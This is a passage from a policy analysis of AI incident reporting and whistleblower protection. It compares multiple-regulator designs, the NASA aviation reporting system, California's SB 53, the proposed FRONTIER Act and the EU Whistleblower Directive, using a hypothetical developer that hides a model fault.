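Economists have studied a related problem, in which a firm bribes its regulator to stay silent. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, assume that regulators are "nonbenevolent", meaning that they will make a private deal with the firm if they profit from it. The government can prevent such deals by paying regulators more for honesty than the firm would pay in bribes. This requirement, called a collusion-proofness constraint, is expensive to meet when the firm has a lot to hide. Laffont and Martimort show that splitting the monitoring tools among several competing regulators, instead of giving them all to one, relaxes the constraint and leaves society better off.

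Suppose Marlow has two faults to hide, and finding each takes a different monitoring tool. If only the first fault might come out, a regulator's silence about it is worth $10 million to Marlow, because the model would stay on sale. If the second fault will come out anyway, that silence is worth only $4 million. A single regulator with both tools knows what else might come out and can hold out for at least $10 million, so the government has to offer more than that for the evidence. If two regulators have one tool each, neither knows what the other has found. A regulator who wants to name a price that Marlow will accept in either case can't ask for more than $4 million. A $5 million reward for the evidence is then enough to keep that regulator honest.

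The result depends on regulators making only such safe offers, which the firm accepts whatever its circumstances. In the example, a bolder regulator could ask for $9 million and, if Marlow refused, hand in the evidence and collect the $5 million. The regulator would lose nothing by trying, unless asking for a bribe is dangerous. Laffont and Martimort say that their result holds under different assumptions about the firm's preferences and the order of moves, but only if the offers are safe.

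Several of the model's assumptions fit AI oversight badly. No agency pays its officials a bonus for publishing a finding against a frontier developer, and a company is more likely to offer an official a future job than a bribe. The officials may also talk to each other or take orders from the same minister, in which case they act as one regulator. The model assumes that the government setting the rewards wants the truth, so it doesn't cover a hostile government. It also assumes that the regulators gather different evidence. If Marlow sends the same vague paragraph to three offices and none of them can inspect anything, all three have the same information. To get the benefit that Laffont and Martimort describe, an oversight scheme might give one recipient the right to demand logs and have another take complaints from the utilities.

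### Why pilots report to NASA

The crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974 showed the danger of sending a warning to too few recipients. The plane flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same ground after misreading the same approach instructions. They reported it to their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The industry had no common way of sharing such reports, according to Flying's *ASRS*, an article on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up after the crash.

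The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots who used it had to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA soon recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme and asked NASA to take over as a third party, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts.

The protection for pilots is generous but limited. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the federal regulation and FAA circular that govern it. The FAA waives only the penalty and may still find that the pilot broke a rule. The waiver does not cover events that reveal a lack of qualification or competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The ten-day reporting deadline runs from the violation or from the date when the person "became aware or should have been aware" of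 it (quoted in NASA 2021). California could add "or should have been aware" to SB 53, whose deadline runs only from actual discovery.

According to NASA, the system had received more than 1,485,000 reports by September 2017 and was taking in about 378 every working day. It had issued over 6,350 hazard alerts, roughly one for every 234 reports. So an office can sift a very large number of reports, mostly minor, and pick out the few that need urgent attention.

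The system's director, Linda Connell, told InvestigateWest that the system's funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept setting records. About ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days, but the staff fully processed only 20% of them. Full processing meant contacting the person who filed the report, writing a summary and adding it to the public database. The number of reports is a poor guide to how often things go wrong, since people choose whether to report. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with any statistical claim based on report counts alone.

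The arrangement protects pilots from their regulator much better than it protects their reports from the government. The FAA pays for the system, and the heads of the FAA and NASA both answer to the president. NASA also cannot ground an aircraft or order an airline to change a procedure. An AI version would be useful for candid reports of near misses from engineers and companies, but it would need at least one other recipient with the power to investigate and sue.

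### Choosing the recipients

The United States has the beginnings of a system with several recipients, though nobody planned it. California's emergency office is already entitled to reports, and New York's new office soon will be. Illinois's emergency-management agency runs a similar law in consultation with the state's attorney general, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Three governors oversee these offices, and the president can't dismiss any of them.

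| Recipient | Who appoints it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | Usually the governor | The president cannot dismiss its head | The governor can, and Congress can displace the state's law |
| State attorney general | Voters, in California, New York and Illinois | Can sue, and need not agree with the governor | Congress can displace the law it enforces |
| Federal agency | The president or a cabinet secretary | Can compare reports from the whole country and handle classified material | One president can direct several agencies |
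| Legislature | Voters | Members of the opposition have a reason to publish | The majority controls committees |
| Foreign safety institute | Another government | The home government cannot dismiss its staff | May depend on the home government's cooperation |
| Court | In the federal system, the president and Senate, for life | Very hard to remove | Waits for someone to bring a case |
| Sealed archive | Nobody has to exercise judgment | Opens on a fixed date | Opens too late to prevent early harm |

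State attorneys general look like the best second recipient for American developers. They already employ investigators and can take a company to court. An elected attorney general may belong to a different party from the governor or want the governor's job, and either could give them a strong motive to reveal what the governor's emergency office has ignored.

Legislators have even more freedom to publish. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in debate. This protection allowed Senator Mike Gravel to put much of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, on the record in 1971. Because legislators have this freedom, developers will resist sending them technical details of an unrepaired flaw. A sensible compromise would be telling a committee's senior members from both parties that a report exists, what it concerns and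 which agency has the details.

A foreign institute is the hardest recipient for an American president to silence directly. But the president could probably keep a report from reaching it more easily than from reaching any other recipient, by classifying the report or restricting its export. An institute that relies on American companies for access to their models may also prefer not to publish a report that embarrasses the American government. A foreign institute is most useful when its own government has a reason to care about the fault, for example because water companies in that country also run Marlow's model.

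A court could hold reports under seal and let a newspaper or a utility ask a judge to open them. A statute would have to give those parties the right to ask, and the utility would need a reason to suspect that a report existed. A public register of filing dates and company names would provide that reason without revealing the reports' contents.

The sealed archive would remove the decision to publish. Marlow would encrypt the report and split the key among five holders so that any three could rebuild it, even if the other two refused. They would open the file after a set period, such as two years. Marlow could put a misleading file in the archive, so the agency that received the original report should keep a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document, and give the hash to the other recipients. When the archive opens, anyone could check whether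 the two versions match.

### How several recipients can become one

A clause in SB 53 could remove California from the list of recipients. According to the text published by CounselStack, the state's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting duty. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, but it need not require reports to California. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, the state treats it as complying for as long as it follows that standard.

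According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, New York and Illinois have similar provisions, which could spare developers duplicate work. The provisions also leave the states in charge. California's office can choose not to designate anything and must withdraw a designation if the federal standard stops qualifying. A developer that breaks the federal standard also breaks state law, but California would have trouble discovering the breach because it would no longer receive the reports. Requiring that the federal rule make developers send the state a copy would fix this and add almost no work for them.

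Preemption is more drastic, because the states have no say in it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", a category the draft itself did not distinguish from preemption. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the floor set by state law into a federal ceiling. LawAI called the draft the best federal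 attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, preferring a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The two sponsors followed in July with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its reporting duty is better than California's in several ways. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody got hurt. The deadline would be 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred, down from 15 days in the June draft, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes. A developer that failed to report could owe $1 million a day.

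The list of recipients is much weaker. Reports would go to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, whom the commerce secretary appoints. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies, but only under regulations that the under secretary "may" write, so the under secretary would control whether anyone else receives the reports. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for several other sets of rules but none for these, and it is unclear how any state could opt in without them.

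A state attorney general who opted in could sue a developer that failed to report, but not while a federal suit over the same violations was under way. If the state sued first, a later federal suit would pause the state's case. A federal attorney general who wanted to protect Marlow could therefore delay the states' cases by bringing a weak suit and drawing it out.

Under the same bill, Congress would receive copies of emergency orders within three days, but for incidents it would receive only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2028.

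The preemption section bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state could argue that SB 53 is not new, since it was already in force. The sponsors evidently disagree, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's, New York's and Illinois's laws as targets of the clause. Courts would have to settle the question. The section is narrower than in the June draft, but it has no expiry date.

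That narrowing won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Carson's group would accept preemption only if the federal system met minimum conditions, and only for the functions Congress chose to take over. The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and shows no later vote.

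On November 19, three other House members published the plan described in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline changes no law and contains no wording for courts to interpret. When a bill follows, its treatment of the states will strongly affect who receives reports. California and New York would remain recipients if the bill set a minimum, let states demand more, and explicitly preserved state reporting duties.

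Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House argues for preemption on the grounds that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. This is a good argument for one national definition of an incident and one form, since a developer should not have to fill in 50 different forms during an emergency, but it does not justify sending the form to only one office. Congress could write a single reporting rule that requires developers to send each report directly to the Commerce Department and to every state attorney general who asks for it.

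A government can also block the creation of a recipient without passing a law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026. It died in the state senate after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a senator, so the pressure may not have worked for long.

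### Leaks, conflicting orders and waiting for someone else

Sending a report to more recipients makes it harder to bury but also more likely to leak. If each of three recipients independently has a 10% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. That is a serious risk when the report describes an unrepaired software flaw. The split-key archive is much safer, because three of its five holders would have to leak their parts before anyone could read the file early. If each holder has a 10% chance of leaking, the chance that at least three do is under 1%. So the technical details should go to the archive and to one or two offices that can protect them, while the other recipients get a plain description of the fault and the hash.

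Several recipients can also give incompatible orders. A state investigator might tell Marlow to preserve the faulty model as evidence while a federal agency tells it to delete every copy, or one office might want the utilities warned immediately while another wants them told nothing until the police finish. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort 1999) finds that splitting authority between two regulators reduces the profit a firm can make from its private information but also makes production less efficient. The law could prevent much of the confusion by letting every recipient ask questions and publish but only one give operational orders. That one office would still have to order any withdrawal, though the others could say publicly that it had not acted.

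The least obvious drawback is that each office may assume another is dealing with the report. Suppose a lone recipient deals properly with 70% of reports. If each of three recipients relaxes because the other two are watching, and deals properly with only 30%, then no one deals properly with about 34% of reports (0.7³), compared with 30% for the lone recipient. Three recipients do better than one only if each still deals properly with more than about a third of reports.

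It would be fairly easy to guard against inaction by giving each recipient ten working days to record, in a log the others can see, that it has read the report and what it intends to do. An office that wrote "no action" would have to put its name to that decision, and if an office wrote nothing, the others would have an obvious reason to ask why.

### Against a hostile developer or government

If Marlow is hostile and the recipients are honest, Marlow can send every office the same three vague sentences. But the state attorney general can demand the logs while the federal agency interviews the managers, and Marlow has to give consistent answers to both. Lobbying one legislature or hiring away one director will no longer be enough to block scrutiny. Marlow can still avoid reporting to anyone by deciding that no report is due.

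Sending reports to several recipients helps most when the federal government is hostile and Marlow is willing to report. Reporting to two agencies under the same president adds little, but an elected state attorney general can investigate and sue, and a foreign institute can warn its own country's utilities. The president can ask Congress to preempt the state's law, but that takes time and happens in public. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would allow a less public way, because the under secretary could never write the opt-in rules. If the state government is the hostile one, an attorney general who does not answer to the governor offers much the same protection.

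Even when Marlow and the federal government work together, Marlow must by law report a qualifying incident to California as well as Washington, as long as SB 53 applies. If federal law displaces that state duty, Marlow can report to the Commerce Department alone, and the department can keep the report to itself. If Marlow decides that no report is due and the department does not press it, the attorney general, the foreign institute and the archive will have no reports to compare, though the engineer who read the logs could still tell them about the incident.

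## Protected channels for whistleblowers

If Marlow decides that no report is due, outsiders will hear about the doctored safety checks only if the engineer tells them, and she could lose a great deal. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported this. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that the law gave him very little help. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks they were worried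 about were not yet illegal.

Legislators have since written protections with AI workers in mind. Any such law must specify who counts as a whistleblower, what they may report and to whom, how much they must prove, and what happens to an employer that retaliates. California's SB 53 sets these terms for frontier developers. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers many industries and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

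At the federal level there is only a bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Six senators from both parties introduced it as S. 1792 in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labor committee; the House version is H.R. 3460. In June 2026 two of the sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. Offering an amendment does not add it to the bill, so the engineer can't rely on it until a final text containing it becomes law.

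| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; any employee, for violations of law | Current and former employees and contractors | Nearly anyone who learns of a breach through work |
| What | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breach of federal law, security lapse, or failure to respond to a serious danger | Breach of EU law |
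| To whom | Attorney general, federal authority, or people inside the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company | The company or an authority; the public under certain conditions |
| Proof in court | Report contributed to the punishment | Report contributed to the punishment | Employer must justify the punishment |
| Remedies | Damages, legal fees, early court orders | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Set by each member state |

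### Who counts as a whistleblower

SB 53 gives its new protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Marlow's engineer reads test logs for a maintenance product, and it isn't obvious that she qualifies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or part of it. A court may have to decide which reading applies, probably after an employee has already lost their job.

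If she does not qualify, California's older whistleblower law still protects her when she reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of law, but she loses protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. She may also be unsure whether SB 53 applies to her employer. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two companies publicly known to have passed the act's computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

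Freelancers have less protection than employees. An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors, but legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, add that protections for outside evaluation organisations were dropped from the bill at the last minute. So if Marlow hires a freelance tester who finds and reports the same doctored checks, it can end his contract. He could argue that a contractor who works full-time for one company is an employee, but he would have to win that argument before a court considered what he reported.

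The federal bill covers contractors, including former ones, but it protects only people whom the company pays, because it defines an employer as someone who compensates the whistleblower for work. This excludes some of the best-placed witnesses. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the bill, describes researchers at evaluation organisations who test unreleased models under unpaid partnerships. Such a researcher might discover that a developer had published only its flattering results, or had set up a test to understate what the model could do. If the developer responded by cutting off access, the researcher would have no claim under the bill. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

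A law's wording on who is covered can leave many whistleblowers unprotected. After Congress protected people who report fraud at listed companies, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many failed because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company itself, and Congress had to amend the law. The EU avoided most of this problem by covering the self-employed, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the whistleblower's report, which would matter in San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

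### What she may report

A covered employee in California may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The threshold is again more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. LawAI notes that, read literally, this excludes a danger expected to kill or seriously injure 49 people. It might also exclude a model that threatened hundreds of people in separate accidents over a year. New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of significant harm to even one person. An engineer who has found some falsified test results can't honestly estimate how many people might die as a result, and she shouldn't have to before telling the attorney general.

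She has a better option if Marlow has broken the transparency rules in SB 53. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If Marlow promised in its framework not to release a model that failed its checks, she could report the broken promise without estimating how many people the model might harm, whether or not she was a covered employee. She could also report a failure to disclose an incident. A lawyer would therefore tell her to look for a violation before trying to show that the model is dangerous.

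The federal bill has no casualty threshold. It protects reports of any violation of federal law connected with AI, of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and of a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues object to the quoted phrase, which no other federal whistleblower law contains. The engineer would have to show both that the danger was real and that Marlow had handled it badly. Marlow could answer that it had held two meetings and opened a ticket. The phrase seems to add little, and Congress could delete it without changing the rest of the bill.

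The bill also doesn't cover violations of state law, which currently contains most American rules on frontier AI. California's law doesn't protect a contractor who reports that Marlow has breached SB 53, and the federal bill would protect him only if the breach also involved a danger that Marlow failed to address.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects employees who report actual or likely breaches of the law, and it does not require a breach to threaten a minimum number of deaths. If the AI Act permits a dangerous practice, an employee who reports it has no protection under the Directive.

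### Whom she may tell

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate. The list omits the state's emergency office, which receives the company's incident reports, although the employee could report a violation of law to that office under the older statute. In LawAI's view, "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, but the federal bill names them expressly.

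Large developers must also run an internal channel that lets covered employees report anonymously. The company must update the whistleblower monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors, except any officer the report accuses. The quarterly rule is valuable because it prevents a middle manager from keeping a complaint from the board indefinitely, and a director who has received one can't later claim ignorance.

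The act gives employees less anonymity than it appears to. If only six people had access to the logs, Marlow could look for the source by questioning those six, and the act does not expressly forbid this. The act also lets the company decide who runs the channel, and it could choose its own lawyers, whose duty is to Marlow. LawAI found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe her report. She could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim if Marlow retaliated.

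SB 53 lets covered employees use the California attorney general's existing hotline, and the Assembly committee's analysis notes that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. LawAI is therefore slightly too pessimistic when it writes that the outside channels carry no confidentiality requirement. The protection is weaker after that review. The act allows the attorney general to pass whistleblowers' reports, like incident reports, to the governor and the federal government after considering trade secrets and security, but it doesn't require considering the employee's confidentiality. Adding that requirement would take four or five words. The act does protect employee confidentiality in the attorney general's annual summary, which starts in 2027.

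Reporting to a sympathetic agency does little good if nobody there understands the report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, asked employees of frontier laboratories whether their concerns would be "understood and acted upon by the government". Ganz and Koch report that every respondent chose "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident". Koch founded the organisation, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents or explain how the group found them, so the sample could be a few people who already distrusted officials. Still, the result would be surprising if confidence were common. California's attorney general has since announced plans to hire an AI expert.

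The EU's AI Office opened a whistleblowing channel in November 2025, and Ganz and Koch suggest that American employees might prefer it if their own government lacks expertise. Their reports would go to more knowledgeable officials, but they might not be protected from retaliation. The EU Whistleblower Directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, which may not stop a company in California from firing an employee there.

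### How much she has to prove

All three laws protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. An engineer who misreads the logs is still protected if a sensible colleague could have read them the same way.

Whistleblowers can find it hard to prove why they were fired. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues considering their own reports can tell who is right.

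SB 53 handles retaliation claims fairly well. The employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. While the case continues, she can ask a judge for a temporary order, which might keep her in her job. The judge must consider that other employees might otherwise stay silent, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The federal bill shifts the burden similarly, using procedures borrowed from the law that protects airline whistleblowers. The EU goes further by presuming retaliation once the employee shows that she reported and then suffered harm, so the employer has to justify what it did. Another California law, SB 497, presumes retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, and Gitau and colleagues would add that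 rule to the federal bill.

### What retaliation costs the company

California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, and SB 53 did not change that maximum. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, the maximum fine is 0.002% of revenue, equivalent to $2 for a person earning $100,000 a year. Kokotajlo stood to lose about $2 million, or 200 times the maximum fine.

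Besides the fine, an employer that violates the general whistleblower law owes damages, and a successful plaintiff can recover her legal fees, as Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains. The federal bill would add reinstatement with the same seniority and twice the back pay owed, with interest. The value of that back pay depends on whether a court counts equity as pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If Marlow's engineer earned that much, spent two years out of work and then won, she would receive about $2.2 million in double back pay with equity included. Without equity, she would receive between $960,000 and $1.25 million, roughly the $1.1 million she lost. Courts have disagreed about unvested equity, and one recently held that stock options are not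 wages. The bill could settle the question with one sentence stating whether equity counts as back pay.

Suppose silence about the fault is worth $10 million to Marlow, and the engineer has an even chance of winning $2.2 million if she sues. Firing her then has an expected cost of $1.1 million, so retaliation is profitable. Gitau and colleagues propose a civil penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty is $5 million, which raises the expected cost to $3.6 million and leaves retaliation profitable. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $100 million, and even a modest chance of losing in court would outweigh the gain. Gitau and colleagues also propose prison terms of up to a year for managers who knowingly retaliate, or up to five years in the worst cases, which may deter executives who would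 willingly spend the company's money on a settlement.

Reinstatement may be the least useful remedy for a whistleblower, even though it sounds like the best one. Few people want to return to a team that they have accused of hiding a fault, and the employer can give a whistleblower her job back without restoring her access to the logs.

### Paying people to report

Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, some existing American laws offer whistleblowers money for information. Under securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million, and by September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

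Awards for whistleblowers seem to help expose and deter fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. False Claims Act awards are common in health care because the government is a major customer, but the industry differs from others in many ways, so the awards may not explain the whole gap. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared firms newly exposed to whistleblower awards with firms already covered by similar state laws. It estimated that the SEC's programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely.

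An award needs a large penalty to draw on, and AI law doesn't yet provide one. Even a 30% share of SB 53's maximum penalty would give the engineer only $300,000. California would have to collect about $6.7 million for the same share to match the $2 million that Kokotajlo risked. The FRONTIER Act's proposed fine of $1 million a day for an unreported incident would reach that sum in a week, although the bill would also need an award clause.

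Critics worry that awards tempt employees to bypass the company's channels, or to wait while the harm and the payment grow. A legislature could address both concerns by paying more for early reports and by treating the date of an internal report as the date of first notice. Awards are harder to design for AI safety because the most useful report often prevents the harm and so leaves no penalty to share. A fixed payment for reports that lead to a confirmed finding, funded by a small levy on developers, would suit those cases better.

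### Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements

A company can discourage employees from reporting concerns before there is any report to retaliate against. A confidentiality agreement may have no legal power to stop employees from speaking to regulators, but those who don't know that will stay silent. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the US Government Accountability Office found in March 2026 that broad agreements have this effect even when they are unenforceable.

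The federal bill would stop a company from using such an agreement against a whistleblower and from forcing her claim into private arbitration, but it would not punish the company for writing the agreement. Under securities law, a company can be punished for the agreement itself, because SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding people from contacting the commission, whether or not anyone was silenced. One case in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 is closer to the SEC's approach. It forbids frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and it requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights.

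These protections would not have solved Kokotajlo's problem, because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public, and SB 53 protects reports to officials and to people inside the company. A developer could write a non-disparagement agreement that allowed reports to regulators but still bought a departing researcher's silence towards everyone else. Legislators could close the gap by banning any agreement that makes vested equity conditional on silence about safety.

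### When the official recipient is hostile

Suppose the engineer reports to the attorney general and nothing happens, or she has reason to think the office will pass her name to Marlow. She should talk to a lawyer first. Conversations with a lawyer are privileged, and a lawyer can approach an agency without naming the client. According to Gitau and colleagues, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's support for people in her position includes introductions to lawyers, some of whom work for free, and grants for legal defence. Its Third Opinion service lets an employee put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. The experts could help her judge whether a quirk in the logs is dangerous before she decides whether to report it.

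Legislators have less reason than an agency to protect the agency's record. On October 13, 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told a committee of the British House of Commons that they had left over safety concerns. The committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned the UK's safety institute and senior officials, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its chair, Liam Byrne, said officials had admitted that the government had not yet decided how or when to act. In Britain, parliamentary privilege prevents anyone from suing witnesses over what they tell a committee. But these witnesses had already left their jobs, so the session shows little about whether a current employee would dare to appear.

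A court is slower but much harder to intimidate. Cities own many water utilities. If Marlow falsely certified to a city-owned utility that its model had passed its safety checks, the engineer might be able to sue under California's false claims law. She would file under seal and could receive a share of any money recovered. The suit would depend on a false statement made to get public money, so this route would not help an employee of a company that sells only to private customers.

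Going to the press is a whistleblower's last resort, and American law gives her almost no protection if she does. The EU's Directive protects public disclosure if an authority has failed to act within the time allowed, normally three months, or if the whistleblower reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. She may also go public at once if the authority may be colluding with the company or involved in the breach. The drafters evidently thought about capture, and American legislators could copy that clause almost word for word. Gitau and colleagues propose something similar for the federal bill, covering cases where official channels have failed, would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

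### Reports that wait for company

An employee who reports first takes the largest risk, because she doesn't know whether anyone will support her. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic propose letting her deposit a report with an intermediary that forwards it only if a set condition is met. Their main example is sexual harassment. A victim names the harasser in a sealed report, and the intermediary releases it once another person has named the same man, so neither has to accuse him alone.

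Suppose three Marlow engineers have seen the doctored checks and each has a 10% chance of reporting alone. The chance that at least one does is about 27%. If an escrow that requires two matching reports raises each engineer's chance of filing to 50%, the chance that at least two file is 50%. This gain depends on having several witnesses. If only one engineer saw the logs, her report would never be matched, so Marlow could defeat the escrow by restricting access. She should therefore be able to set a date when her report goes to the attorney general even without a match, or to release it herself at any time.

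The escrow also needs a legal basis. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists an independent intermediary among the recipients, so depositing a detailed report with a nonprofit could breach a confidentiality agreement. The attorney general could run the escrow, but then a hostile attorney general would hold every unmatched report. It would be better for the statute to name an outside operator and split the decryption key, as with the sealed archive.

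In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel study how an investigator should respond to a tip when the culprit can threaten the person who gave it. If the investigator acts only on tips, the culprit can infer from any investigation that somebody has talked. When there is only one possible informant, keeping her name secret does not help. The investigator should therefore sometimes investigate without a tip and sometimes not investigate after receiving one.

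Suppose Marlow threatens to fire the engineer if inspectors appear. If they come after every report and at no other time, reporting raises her chance of losing her job from zero to 100%. If the agency instead inspects in 60% of quarters with a report and 20% of quarters without one, reporting raises her risk by only 40 percentage points. Marlow also has more reason not to carry out the threat, because doing so would mean firing her in 20% of the quarters when she kept quiet. And if she reports in 10% of quarters, Marlow can be only 25% sure that an inspection followed a report.

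This means the agency leaves four in ten reports without an inspection that quarter, which would be unacceptable if lives were at immediate risk. The random inspections are still useful because they can find faults that nobody has reported. To avoid identifying the whistleblower, inspectors also have to make broad requests, such as three months of logs from every product team instead of one particular log from March.

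Good experimental evidence supports deliberate blurring, though it comes from a very different workplace. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by telephone. For some workers, the system recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so no manager could infer from a recorded complaint that the worker had made one. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271% from a base of 1.8%, and reports of physical harassment by 290% from 1.5%. A frontier laboratory could use the same method to ask its technical staff every quarter whether they had seen anyone falsify or suppress a safety result. It would learn roughly how common the problem was, but not where it was happening.

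Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model also suggests that a company may have no complaints because it has scared people out of reporting, so California's first annual count of whistleblower reports will be as hard to interpret as its count of incidents.

### Government staff and classified work

A civil servant who finds that a government department is misusing an AI model has better rights than Marlow's engineer in one respect. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act lets most government employees report a substantial and specific danger to the public even if nobody has broken the law. The Act does not cover intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the NSA, but their employees can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

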